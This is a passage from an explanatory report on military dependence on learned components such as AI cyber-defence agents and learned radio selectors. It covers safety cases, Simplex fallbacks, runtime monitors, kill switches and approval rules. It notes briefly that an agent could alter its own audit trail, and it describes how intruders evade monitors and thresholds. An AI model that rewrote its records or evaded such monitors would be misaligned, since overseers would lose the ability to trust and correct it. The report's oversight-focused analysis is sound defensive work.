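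Weekly testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If a supplier submitted 52 independent versions with that failure rate in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be 93 per cent. Developers who see the same test cases every week will also start to fit the model to them, even without meaning to. Some cases should therefore stay secret, and testers should replace them regularly.

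A safety case can keep track of all this. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim and a list of the assumptions. For the alert sorter at a division headquarters, part of one might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter hides fewer than 1 in 1,000 hostile alerts in the tested mix of attacks | 3,000 independent range trials without a miss | After every retraining |
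| It works at headquarters that supplied no training data | Results from withheld sites and later dates | After every retraining and before use at a new kind of site |
| Known methods of attack do not hide an alert | Red-team report with the methods, access and hours | Recorded attacks weekly, a full red team every few months |
| A supervisor can restore the old priority rules in ten minutes | Timed drill on the live system | When the software, the rules or the watch team changes |

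Each piece of evidence should include the version number of the model it came from. When the unit installs a new version, the first three claims are unsupported until somebody repeats the tests. The safety case should name the person who decides whether the sorter may run in the meantime.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. People may easily make the same assumption about a learned component that has run for months without a visible failure, so the reviewer should have the time and authority to try to prove the safety case wrong.

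## How can a network keep working when a learned component fails?

Tests cannot rule out every failure, so a force that relies on a learned component also needs a simpler fallback and a check that switches to it in time. This works fairly well for radios because they can soon detect whether their messages arrive. It is harder in cyber defence, where there may be no sign that an agent has misjudged an attack. In both cases, the fallback is of little use if the event that makes the learned component fail also makes the fallback fail.

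### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Crenshaw's dissertation builds on a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A safe controller, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, serves as the backup. A runtime monitor switches control to the backup when the neural network's behaviour looks dangerous or its answer arrives too late. Nesti and colleagues built versions for a small rover and for a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. They put the monitor and the safe controller in a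 separate software compartment to protect them from an intruder who took over the neural network's operating system.

The safe controller can do less than the learned one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to maintain or recover safety. A rover can do that by stopping, but a radio that stops transmitting is no help to a platoon waiting for orders. A military network therefore has to define safety as some minimum service, such as delivering short text messages.

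Simplex works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose a fast but unproven program sorts a list of numbers. A few lines of code can check that the result is in order and that no number is missing. If the check fails, a slow, proven program can redo the job, so the final list is always correct. Simplex is less suited to an agent that disconnects servers, because no short check can show whether disconnecting a server was right.

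*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge, because engineers have to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They can calculate, for example, how far a pendulum can lean before the safe controller can no longer recover it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can even replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In their simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions although their neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. Engineers have no equations to predict an intruder's next action as they do for an aircraft's motion, so Simplex is a sensible structure for cyber defence but lacks the mathematical guarantee there.

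### A radio that falls back to a fixed waveform

Suppose a platoon leader's radio and the vehicle it talks to use a learned model to choose channels. With a fallback, the link might work like this:

1. The model picks a channel and a modulation for the next message.
2. Written rules check that the unit may use that frequency and power.
3. The receiving radio verifies the message's checksum and sends an acknowledgement.
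4. Once a minute, the monitor counts how many of the last 20 messages failed. If there were eight or more, both radios change to a preset hopset and a slow, robust modulation.
5. Every ten minutes, the radios send 20 test messages using the learned model. They return to it if at least 18 arrive.

The standard is stricter for returning than for staying, a gap engineers call hysteresis. This keeps the radios from switching back and forth on a borderline link. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

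The choice of eight failures is a compromise. Assume that a healthy link loses 5 per cent of its messages, a jammed one loses half, and each loss is independent:

| Failures in 20 that trigger the switch | False switches on a healthy link | Jammed link detected within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about four a day | 99% |
| 8 | about one in eight months | 87% |

The higher limit has little downside, because the monitor checks again a minute later and will have detected 98 per cent of jammed links by then. Real losses tend to occur in clusters, for example when a vehicle passes behind a hill, so false switches would be more common than in the table.

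Radios also have to switch to their fallback together. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving each component its own Simplex wrapper does not make the whole system safe, because the components interact. A radio that switches alone loses contact with every radio that has not switched, and it can't signal them to follow because the link has just failed. The unit can solve this by agreeing on a rule beforehand, such as changing to the fallback hopset after 30 seconds without a valid message.

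The fallback is more robust mainly because it is slower. If the transmitter takes 100 times as long to send each bit, the receiver collects 100 times as much energy per bit and can tolerate about 20 decibels more noise. A link that carried a million bits a second would then carry 10,000. A 300-character order would take only a quarter of a second, but a one-megabyte map would take more than 13 minutes.

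An enemy may use false activity to steer the radio onto a channel that the enemy can monitor. Every message still arrives, so counting lost messages will not reveal the attack.

### A cyber defence agent that falls back to alerts and playbooks

For a cyber defence agent, the simplest fallback is to stop acting and send the alert to an analyst, along with a playbook, the written steps for dealing with that kind of attack. A force does not have to choose between full autonomy and none. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose four levels of control:

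- At the advisory level, the agent only makes suggestions and a person approves each action.
- At the reversible level, it can take actions that staff can roll back within a set time, such as isolating one computer.
- At the high-impact level, it can take serious actions that someone has authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards.
- When halted, it keeps only minimal powers.

Kang and colleagues also limit what an agent may do according to the type of machine, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the action itself. In their example, the agent may isolate a test computer but never revoke credentials across a whole organisation. A monitor can enforce these limits without checking whether the agent has interpreted the attack correctly.

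Software can also run the playbook. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) compares a learned defender with a fixed one that plants a decoy service on a public-facing server and a decoy file on an internal server. The fixed defender isolates any machine that triggers a decoy or raises a serious alert, and reboots it once if no more alerts arrive. The paper treats the fixed defender as the "operational floor" that a learned defender should exceed. A force could keep the fixed defender as a fallback because staff can predict what it will do. However, an intruder who recognises the decoys can avoid them.

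Stopping a rover is safe, but halting a cyber-defence agent leaves the intruder free to move, and isolating a server interrupts the work that depends on it. Commanders therefore have to choose a fallback for each machine. Isolation may be best for a spare office computer, while an alert to the watch team may be safer for the server that carries a division's orders.

### How a monitor detects trouble

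A monitor can look at the model's confidence, at how far the situation is from the training data, or at whether two models disagree.

Confidence is the easiest to use because most classifiers already produce it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) tested it on photographs, with the threshold set so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5 per cent of familiar images. An ordinary confidence score detected about 65 per cent of unfamiliar images, and their improved score detected about 96 per cent. These figures come from one network and one pair of image collections, with no attacker. A detector may do much worse against an attacker. The one that Zhang and colleagues built for radio signals missed 32 per cent of attacks designed to evade it.

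*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes a monitor that measures distance from the training data. The monitor learns how often each combination of situation and action led to each result in training. In use, it flags any result whose probability is below a threshold, so that experts can take over. Suppose the agent restored the same server 1,000 times in training. The alerts stopped 970 times and continued 29 times, and once the server disappeared from the network. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the monitor would flag another disappearance.

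Samaddar and colleagues tested this in the CAGE Challenge 2 simulator, including against an attacker that first explores the network and then goes straight to the operational server. A follow-up, *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), describes an agent that checks written conditions as it runs, including whether it is still within the training distribution. Both monitors react to unfamiliar events, so an intruder whose activity looks ordinary may not trigger them.

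This kind of monitor is hard to adjust for radio. Haigh points out that in radio "surprise is normal". Weather, terrain and other transmitters produce new conditions all the time, so a strict threshold would keep rejecting harmless signals and a loose one would let dangerous ones pass.

A monitor based on disagreement needs a second model. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a defending model with a more conservative one and treats a wide gap between their choices as a sign of uncertainty. The system combines this gap with the strength of the evidence and the quality of the explanation to decide whether to act or consult a person. If an attack causes the same error in both models, their choices will match and the monitor will not flag the error.

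Monitors produce false alarms for the same reason that intrusion detectors do. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them wrong. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the correct decisions would hand over about 509 decisions a day to people, and nine of those would be errors. Reviewing them at the pace of the university analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues would occupy three to seven people around the clock, and one wrong decision a day would still go ahead.

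### The Army's controls for IRON

The US Army has asked for several such controls in IRON, the automated-response system of its Project Griffin. It is meant to act when suspicious behaviour meets set thresholds, according to IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. DefenseScoop reports that IRON's commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. These are requirements for a pilot, and nobody has published tests of how well the controls work.

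| Control | What it helps with | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable confidence thresholds | Drastic action on weak evidence | Drastic action on a confident mistake |
| Master kill switch | A series of bad decisions, once somebody notices | Actions already carried out |
| Undo function | Blocks and disconnections that staff can reverse | Harm done before the reversal |
| Full audit trail | Repeated errors whose cause nobody understands | The first error |

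The thresholds determine how strongly IRON may respond. Administrators might allow a temporary block at 70 per cent confidence but require 95 per cent before the system isolates a computer. These thresholds protect the network only if the system is right about as often as its confidence implies. An enemy or an unfamiliar network can cause a model to give wrong answers with high confidence. If administrators raise the thresholds to be safe, the system will also respond too weakly to some real attacks.

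The kill switch must stop pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds. But even the slowest agent in the tests by Wolk and colleagues could choose more than 170 actions in five seconds, and a person would have to notice that something was wrong before using the switch. A limit on how many computers IRON may isolate in a minute would contain the damage without waiting for a person to act.

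Undoing a disconnection restores the link, but it can't make up for the 20 minutes in which a brigade had no orders. The undo command also has to reach the affected computer, which may be impossible if the original action cut it off. A firewall block that expires automatically avoids this problem. Kang and colleagues would also require staff to rehearse the rollback. If a rehearsal failed or took too long, the agent would lose the power to act on its own until a rehearsal passed.

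IRON must record every action in a service ticket. The record would help staff find out why the system keeps disconnecting the same server, but it could mislead them if an intruder or the agent altered it. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend sending evidence through a one-way channel to a store that the agent cannot rewrite.

They also describe a hypothetical failure that most of these controls would not have prevented. An agent notices a server renaming files in bulk, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates it, but the renaming is part of an approved data migration. In their assessment, the logging, human override and rollback all pass, yet customers still lose service because nobody had told the agent about the migration. Military networks face similar situations, such as when a headquarters packs up to move.

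### Why the fallback must fail for different reasons

How much a fallback helps depends on how often it works while the main system is down:

total = a + (1 − a)b

A unit has a working link for a + (1 − a)b of the time, where a is the share of time that the learned link works and b is the share of its outage time in which the fallback works. If the learned link works 95 per cent of the time and the fallback covers 80 per cent of the rest, the total is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 99 per cent. If the jamming that defeats the learned link also reduces the fallback's coverage to 40 per cent, the total falls to 97 per cent. The unit then has no link for about 43 minutes a day, three times as long as with 80 per cent coverage.

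Ordinary availability figures can hide how often a fallback fails at the same time as the learned link. Suppose the learned link works 95 per cent of the time, and the fallback works whenever the learned link does and in 40 per cent of its outages. The fallback is then available 97 per cent of the time. A planner who assumed that the two fail independently would expect a combined availability of 99.85 per cent, or about two minutes without a link each day, when the actual figure is about 43 minutes. A buyer should therefore test the fallback under the jamming that defeats the learned model.

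The calculation also assumes that the switch always works. If the monitor misses a tenth of the outages, the 99 per cent in the better case falls to 98.6 per cent.

Identical copies share the same faults, so the established defence is to use different designs, as *GURU* (2026) notes of digital controls in nuclear plants. A second neural network trained on the same recordings is therefore a poor fallback for the first. A written hopset still works if the model fails, but if it runs on the same radio, it stops when the battery dies or the antenna breaks. Even the design by Nesti and colleagues, which separates the two controllers in software, runs both on one chip, so a hardware fault could stop them together.

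A cyber defence playbook and the agent can share dependencies that are easy to miss. If both get their alerts from the same sensors, an intruder who disables the sensors cuts off alerts to both. If both act through Microsoft Defender, neither can act while Defender is down.

### Primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means

A military PACE plan lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication in the order in which a unit should try them. A plan for the platoon leader might look like this:

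| Means | Example | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Radio with a learned channel selector | Jamming unlike anything in its training data |
| Alternate | The same radio on a preset hopset | Strong jamming across the whole band, or a dead battery |
| Contingency | Satellite text terminal | Jamming of the satellite link, or a provider's outage |
| Emergency | A runner with a written note | Distance or enemy fire |

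The first two means share a radio, so they offer less protection than two independent means would. Adding a third that fails for different reasons can help more than improving the second. If the hopset works in 40 per cent of outages, the link is up 97 per cent of the time. Improving the hopset so that it works in 60 per cent of outages raises the total to 98 per cent. Adding a satellite terminal instead, which works in 90 per cent of the remaining outages, raises it to 99.7 per cent.

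The plan also needs a clear signal, known to everyone, for changing from one means of communication to the next. If the platoon leader moves to the satellite terminal after ten minutes of silence while headquarters waits for an hour, they will spend 50 minutes listening on different systems. Planners should decide which messages matter most, because not every backup can carry all of them. A runner, for example, cannot carry live video.

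A watch team could write a similar list for its defences, with the learned agent as the primary means, an automated playbook as the alternate, and analysts working from raw alerts as the contingency. For an emergency, it could prepare to disconnect its most important servers by hand and keep the headquarters running on paper.

### What a fallback costs

A second radio and its batteries add to the weight a soldier carries. A single radio that listens on both waveforms at once avoids this but uses more power. Some designs for autonomous machines run the learned and safe parts on separate computers, which Nesti and colleagues consider unsuitable where space and power are limited. Their alternative needs less hardware, but engineers must carefully measure how long the learned and safe compartments take to exchange data, because a delay can make the system unstable.

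The fallback also needs maintenance while nobody is using it. The unit has to load current hopsets and encryption keys, update the playbook when a server moves, and keep people practised in the manual method. Otherwise, it may discover during an attack that the playbook refers to a server it has since replaced.

Response also becomes slower. When an agent hands an alert to a person, an action that would have taken seconds may take ten or twenty minutes. That delay may not matter for a suspicious login on an office computer, but if malware is spreading through the network, hundreds of machines could be infected before anyone approves isolating the first one.

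### Can an enemy trigger the switch?

An enemy who can't defeat the learned link may be able to force the unit off it. In the radio example, eight failed messages in a minute trigger the switch. If each message lasts 50 milliseconds, a jammer can cut the link to a hundredth of its normal speed for ten minutes by transmitting for only 0.4 seconds. It can then keep the link slow by spoiling three of the 20 test messages each time the radios try to switch back. The jammer still has to find the messages, which is difficult when the radios keep changing channel, but it needs far less energy than it would to block every message.

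In the traditional Simplex design, a single trigger is enough to put the simpler controller in charge permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They add a way to switch back to the neural controller, and retrain it after it makes an unsafe choice. They tested this on systems including a rover and an artificial pancreas, where no opponent was trying to cause unsafe choices. In a military radio, an enemy could supply some of the examples used for retraining.

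Returning to the learned link sooner shortens each interruption, but it lets the enemy force the radios to switch back and forth, and they may lose messages at every switch. Testing the learned link at irregular times makes the tests harder to jam. The radios could also send the most urgent messages over both links at once, so that those messages do not depend on the switch.

An enemy can also benefit from forcing a unit onto its fallback, especially if the unit loses a lot by switching. Criminals have used fake base stations to push mobile phones from newer networks down to 2G, whose encryption is much weaker. A military fallback should therefore have the same encryption as the main link, and planners should assume that the enemy has studied the fallback's waveform.

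In cyber defence, an intruder could flood the monitor with unusual but harmless events. The monitor would send each one to an analyst, and the intruder could begin the real attack once the queue was long. An automated playbook would help, because it keeps responding to clear-cut alerts while the analysts work through the rest. An intruder who knows the thresholds could also stay just below them, so that the monitor never hands over control.

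The kill switch is also a target, because someone with a stolen administrator's account could use it to stop the Army's fastest responses just before an attack. Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting an agent, so that an intruder who blocks one channel cannot keep the agent running, but each channel also gives an impostor another way to stop it. The Army could let any authorised operator halt IRON at once, provided that the halt alerts the rest of the watch team and automatically starts the written playbook. Restarting IRON could then require two people, since a delay does less harm if the playbook is already running.

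## What do military rules require of these systems?

The best-known American policy on military autonomy does not apply to an agent that isolates computers or to a radio that picks its own channel. General rules on cybersecurity, software and radio spectrum do apply, but they mostly concern whether a system is secure. Few require a force to show that it could keep working without a learned component.

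### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that operators can deactivate it and that its testing accounts for enemy action. Before fielding, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

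The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The first exclusion covers the agent, and the last covers an ordinary communications radio.

It is less clear whether the directive covers electronic attack, which it does not mention by name. A jammer that chose its own targets might count as an autonomous weapon, but it would probably not need the senior review, since the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. It would still have to pass the directive's tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt. A radio that avoids jamming could therefore come under the directive after a software update that let it jam the enemy in return.

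The directive lists jamming, spoofing and supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure, and all of these could affect a learned radio. But it seeks to limit failures mainly to prevent the use of force against unintended targets. A weapon that stopped working would not harm an unintended target, however much the troops relied on it, so the directive offers little protection against dependence even for the systems it covers.

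The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 directive by 3 September and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a dispute in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for AI-assisted bombing.

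Part of that dispute concerns definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing ones. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software behind a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. That change could bring more targeting software under the directive, but an agent that defends a network would stay outside it unless the Pentagon also removed the exclusion for cyberspace.

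### Security approval, software rules and AI principles

Both the agent and the radio need an authority to operate, a senior official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a network. Staff first assess how much harm would follow if somebody stole or altered the system's data or made the system unavailable. They then choose security controls and test them. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a replacement for this process, with more automation and continuous monitoring.

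Assessing a system's availability could make dependence on it part of the approval decision. The approval process draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which includes contingency plans and alternative security mechanisms for when the main one fails. But NIST's standard baselines leave the alternative mechanisms optional. A command might therefore get approval for an alert sorter with a plan to restore it from a backup but none for working without it. If the model had become unreliable, the backup would only restore the same faulty model.

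A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, adds some duties for AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that each part of the department must assess the risks of every AI-enabled capability for its particular use, check the capability's performance before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. The instruction seems broad enough to cover both examples, but it leaves much of the checking to the organisation that wants to use the system.

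The instruction also requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical software. This requirement would apply if an agent wrote a patch for a server, but not if it isolated the server, because isolation changes no code. Isolating the server could still do more harm than patching it.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes stricter conditions for AI services that help write the department's own software. These services need formal cybersecurity approval and must meet requirements in a separate guide to AI security risks. Developers must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software. These records could help the department trace its dependence on a supplier, though they would not necessarily include a model that runs inside the finished product.

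The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply much more widely than the weapons directive. They call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch it off. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for putting responsible AI into practice, including real-time monitoring. But Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the tenets, points out that they are "not a department instruction".

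KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises that review, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the projects mainly concerned tasks such as finding targets. The results are still a concern for learned radios and intrusion detectors, whose accuracy can fall unnoticed unless somebody monitors it.

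### Laws and orders on AI security and suppliers

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on securing AI against threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and supply chain attacks. These threats are important for a cyber defence agent, but a unit that depends on a perfectly secure model can still be helpless when the model stops working.

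The act also calls for isolated environments for testing AI, according to GovLoop's *Protecting the Pentagon*. Its author, Travis Rosiek, recommends keeping unalterable backups of training data so that a force can retrain a poisoned model. He works for Rubrik, which sells backup products, but the advice is reasonable. The force would still need a way to defend its network during retraining.

Congress has not yet passed a successor to the act. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed its version of the 2027 act in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress has to start again.

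The June presidential memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to make it easier to adopt models from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

That requirement is hard to meet in full. The memorandum lets agencies use contract clauses, but a clause can only forbid a cloud provider from switching off a model, not prevent it. Keeping a copy on the force's own hardware gives much better protection. For radios, neither a contract nor a local copy can stop an enemy from degrading a link by jamming it.

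Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude, so a year may be enough for an orderly change. Ending a contract at once, however, could cause the loss of capability that the memorandum is meant to prevent.

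The memorandum does less about other kinds of dependence. It orders training in what AI can and cannot do, but not practice in working without it. It also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from attacks and malfunctions, but none of its published orders use the term. A classified annex may fill the gap. The standard test methods the memorandum ordered, due in early October, may also remain partly secret.

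The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns forces against relying too heavily on AI results without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of the news agency's report. The doctrine also describes systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. The warning would suit a watch team that accepts an agent's verdicts too readily, but the doctrine is about choosing targets, not defending networks.

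DiMolfetta (2026) reported in early September, in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, that officials had previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since published the strategy, so it is not yet a usable source of requirements for defensive agents.

### The classification pilot

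An order of 5 October 2026 calls for an "AI classification pilot", which uses AI to help decide the secrecy level of military documents. The Vanguard USA mentions the order alongside questions about controlling AI, but the pilot does not sort AI systems by risk. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, put the Air Force secretary in charge and gave him 180 days to begin, until 3 April 2027. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the work.

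The pilot therefore sets no requirements for the agent or the radio, but it could create a new dependence. If it succeeds, its software will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original decisions on secrecy, which specially appointed officials have made until now. The department did not immediately say which AI models it would use (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

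There is a good case for trying AI in document classification. According to an Air Force notice, the present process produces many errors, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes and help information move between allies. But he warned that AI might misclassify documents faster than people do. A report of a new jamming technique might never reach an allied radio unit that needs it if it is classified too high, or could show the enemy what American forces have detected if it is classified too low.

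### Approvals for an agent and a radio in the United States

Suppose an Army command wants to deploy both example systems. The agent may isolate computers on the Army's own network, and the radio may choose among channels but cannot jam anyone. The approvals would look roughly like this:

| Question | Agent that isolates machines | Radio that picks its own channel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need senior review as an autonomous weapon? | No | No |
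| Who accepts the cybersecurity risk? | The official who grants authority to operate | The official who grants authority to operate |
| Who checks its performance? | Mainly the organisation that deploys it | Mainly the organisation that deploys it |
| Does it need permission to use the spectrum? | No | Yes, for the equipment and for the frequencies |
| Who limits what it may do alone? | At Army Cyber Command, a governance board | Spectrum managers and the unit's signal staff |

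Unlike the agent, the radio needs outside approval from spectrum managers, who have to certify the equipment and assign its frequencies. When the unit goes abroad, the host country usually has to agree as well. A radio that picks from 20 channels already assigned to its unit should need no further permission to switch between them. One that could move to any quiet frequency would need permission for a whole band, and other users might object. This approval process limits interference with other users, but it does not establish whether the platoon can communicate when the learned selector fails.

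No one outside the command limits the agent's actions the way a spectrum manager limits a radio's. The Army is still deciding which responses agents may carry out, so the governance board's decisions will matter more than any published rule. The board could require a tested fallback before it gives an agent more freedom, but the command has not said publicly whether the board does.

International law matters more if the agent acts on someone else's computers. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* explains that the law of war defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Isolating one's own server is not an attack. States and lawyers disagree about whether disabling an enemy's server without physically damaging it is an attack, and a treaty is unlikely to settle the question soon. An agent's permissions should therefore keep it on its own network unless lawyers have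 reviewed what it may do elsewhere.

### Rules in Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, so on its face it applies to both the agent and the radio. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems. The ministry's reliability principle also calls for continued testing as systems learn or enter new contexts. This suits learned radios well, because many of them fail when the location or receiver changes. But none of the ministry's five ethical principles expressly covers the loss of a supplier or of the staff's manual skills.

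NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Like the Pentagon's, they include testing throughout a system's life and the ability to deactivate it. NATO created a review board in 2022 to turn the principles into practical standards, but member states remain responsible for applying them to their own forces. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on military projects, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2025 that buyers can use as non-binding guidance.

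The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it sets no requirements for a purely military agent or radio. If a company sells an intrusion detector to both an army and a bank, the act can still apply to the civilian version. A developer that puts a general-purpose language model on the European market has duties under the act, even if an army later builds an agent on that model. Those duties may give the army better documentation, but they do not require anyone to test the agent on a military network.

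### Do approval rules cause harmful delay, or are they too weak?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is the most prominent critic of slow approval. In his January 2026 AI strategy, he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In a September memo on defences against drones, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must explain any refusal in writing, and that a request unanswered after 30 days goes to Hegseth's front office.

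The drone memo shows what faster approval could look like, though it does not cover ordinary radios or network defence. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the department's announcement, gives a target of approving tested systems to operate within days or weeks instead of months. The department also plans to use AI-driven software to coordinate and authorise the use of radio frequencies. This software could help radio units too, provided staff can still assign frequencies by hand if it fails.

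Under Secretary Emil Michael made a similar argument about software in an October memorandum, which warned against organisations "hidebound by cumbersome processes" and ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will consider a security approval that several parts of the department could share.

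If a cyber defence agent arrived almost two months late, as ChatGPT did on GenAI.mil, the network would lack its protection during that time. But the delay alone would not show that the security testing was unnecessary.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, considers the rules too weak. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the June memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC is mainly concerned with surveillance and civil liberties, so meeting its objections would not necessarily lead to better fallbacks. Czyz's findings are more relevant to whether military systems work safely, because they suggest that some project teams do not follow even the existing guidance.

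Some of the delay is probably avoidable. Hegseth's drone memo bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This can save months with little added risk for conventional equipment, but it is harder to tell what counts as the same system when a component is learned. If officials did not count retraining, or a radio's move to a new region, as a material change, an old approval could cover a system that nobody had tested.

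The same memo allows interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Interim approval would be sensible for an agent that can isolate a spare office computer for ten minutes, but much less sensible for one that can disconnect the server that carries a division's orders.
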